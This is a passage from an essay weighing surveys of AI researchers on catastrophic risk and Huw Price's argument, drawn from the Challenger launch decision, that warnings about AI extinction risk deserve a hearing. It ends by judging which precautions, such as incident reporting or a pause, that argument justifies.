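Only 7.6% of those invited responded, and the researchers warn that respondents may not be typical. Their question also measures something different from the 2023 survey, in which the median researcher put existential risk at 5% or 10%. Someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud. O'Donovan and colleagues dislike the 2023 survey because it asked for probabilities and so hid how uncertain researchers are, but the results are compatible. A campaigner can accurately say that many AI researchers see a real chance of catastrophe, but not that it is the main worry for most of them.

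In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) explains why a minority's warning can deserve a hearing. Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, starts from the same principle as the *C*/*L* rule, that people can safely ignore a disastrous failure only if it is extremely unlikely. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' seals, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail and advised against the launch. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by this advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

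Price thinks *Nature* made a similar mistake when its editorial dismissed "fearmongering narratives" and questioned the motives of the scientists involved. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the danger aside, because ignoring a real danger would do far more harm than investigating a false one. He uses commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI.

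Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He replies that nobody had large trials for the shuttle either, and that decisions about risk often rest on experts' rough judgements. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that the *C*/*L* rule is weak when the claimed loss is enormous. He concedes this in general but says it doesn't apply here, because the probabilities AI researchers give are far from tiny.

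His argument is a convincing case against ridicule, but it doesn't establish how much anyone should give up to reduce the risk, because some precautions need more justification than paying attention does. A duty to report incidents is a small enough burden to make sense even if the chance of catastrophe is very small. A long pause would delay medicines and other benefits, so its supporters need to show a higher probability of catastrophe or better evidence that the pause would work.
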